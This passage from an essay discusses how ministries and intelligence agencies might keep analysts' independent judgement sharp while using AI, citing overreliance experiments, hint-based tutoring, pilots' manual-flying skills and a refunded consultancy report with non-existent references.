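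AI could also help a small ministry question its consultants. An official who receives a 200-page report could ask a model to list the assumptions, repeat the calculations and look up every reference. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report costing about A$440,000, after an academic noticed references to works that did not exist. Deloitte had used AI to help prepare the report. A model with access to a library catalogue could have flagged those references before the government published it. But the academic recognised the errors because he knew the field, and an official without that knowledge might not have thought to check.

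### Ways of keeping skill

A ministry could require analysts to write down their own judgement before they consult the AI, which should make it harder to accept a bad answer without thinking. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as making people decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance on it. Participants liked the most effective measures least, so busy officials might try to get round them.

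However, recording a first judgement may not be enough to maintain skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy before receiving AI help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks.

Changing what the AI provides looks more promising. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave students hints instead of solutions. It improved their practice scores by 127 per cent, and they did not do detectably worse than other students on the exam, which they took without AI. A ministry could give its juniors a similar version, which might prompt them to suggest other explanations for the brigades' movements before it offered an assessment. But the students had to learn methods their teachers already knew, and nobody has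 tested whether hints would work as well for judging a rival's intentions.

The most familiar way to maintain a skill is to practise it unaided. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, years after dropping the subject, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Pilots regularly practise flying without automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Analysts might likewise still write fluent briefings long after losing practice at working out what the evidence means.

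Pfaff recommends that analysts mark which parts of their work came from AI, argue against the prevailing view and use several models. These are sensible precautions, but nobody seems to have tested whether they preserve skill in an intelligence agency. An agency could find out by having half of its offices, chosen at random, assess one case a fortnight without AI. After a year or two, it could give analysts from every office the same new questions, again without AI, and score their answers once the outcomes were known.

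The exercises need not reduce output much. Suppose AI makes an analyst 50% more productive, so that she does fifteen days' work in ten. If she worked one of those ten days without it, she would still do 14.5 days' work. The ministry would lose a tenth of the gain from AI, and it would have regular evidence of which analysts could still judge a border crisis on their own.
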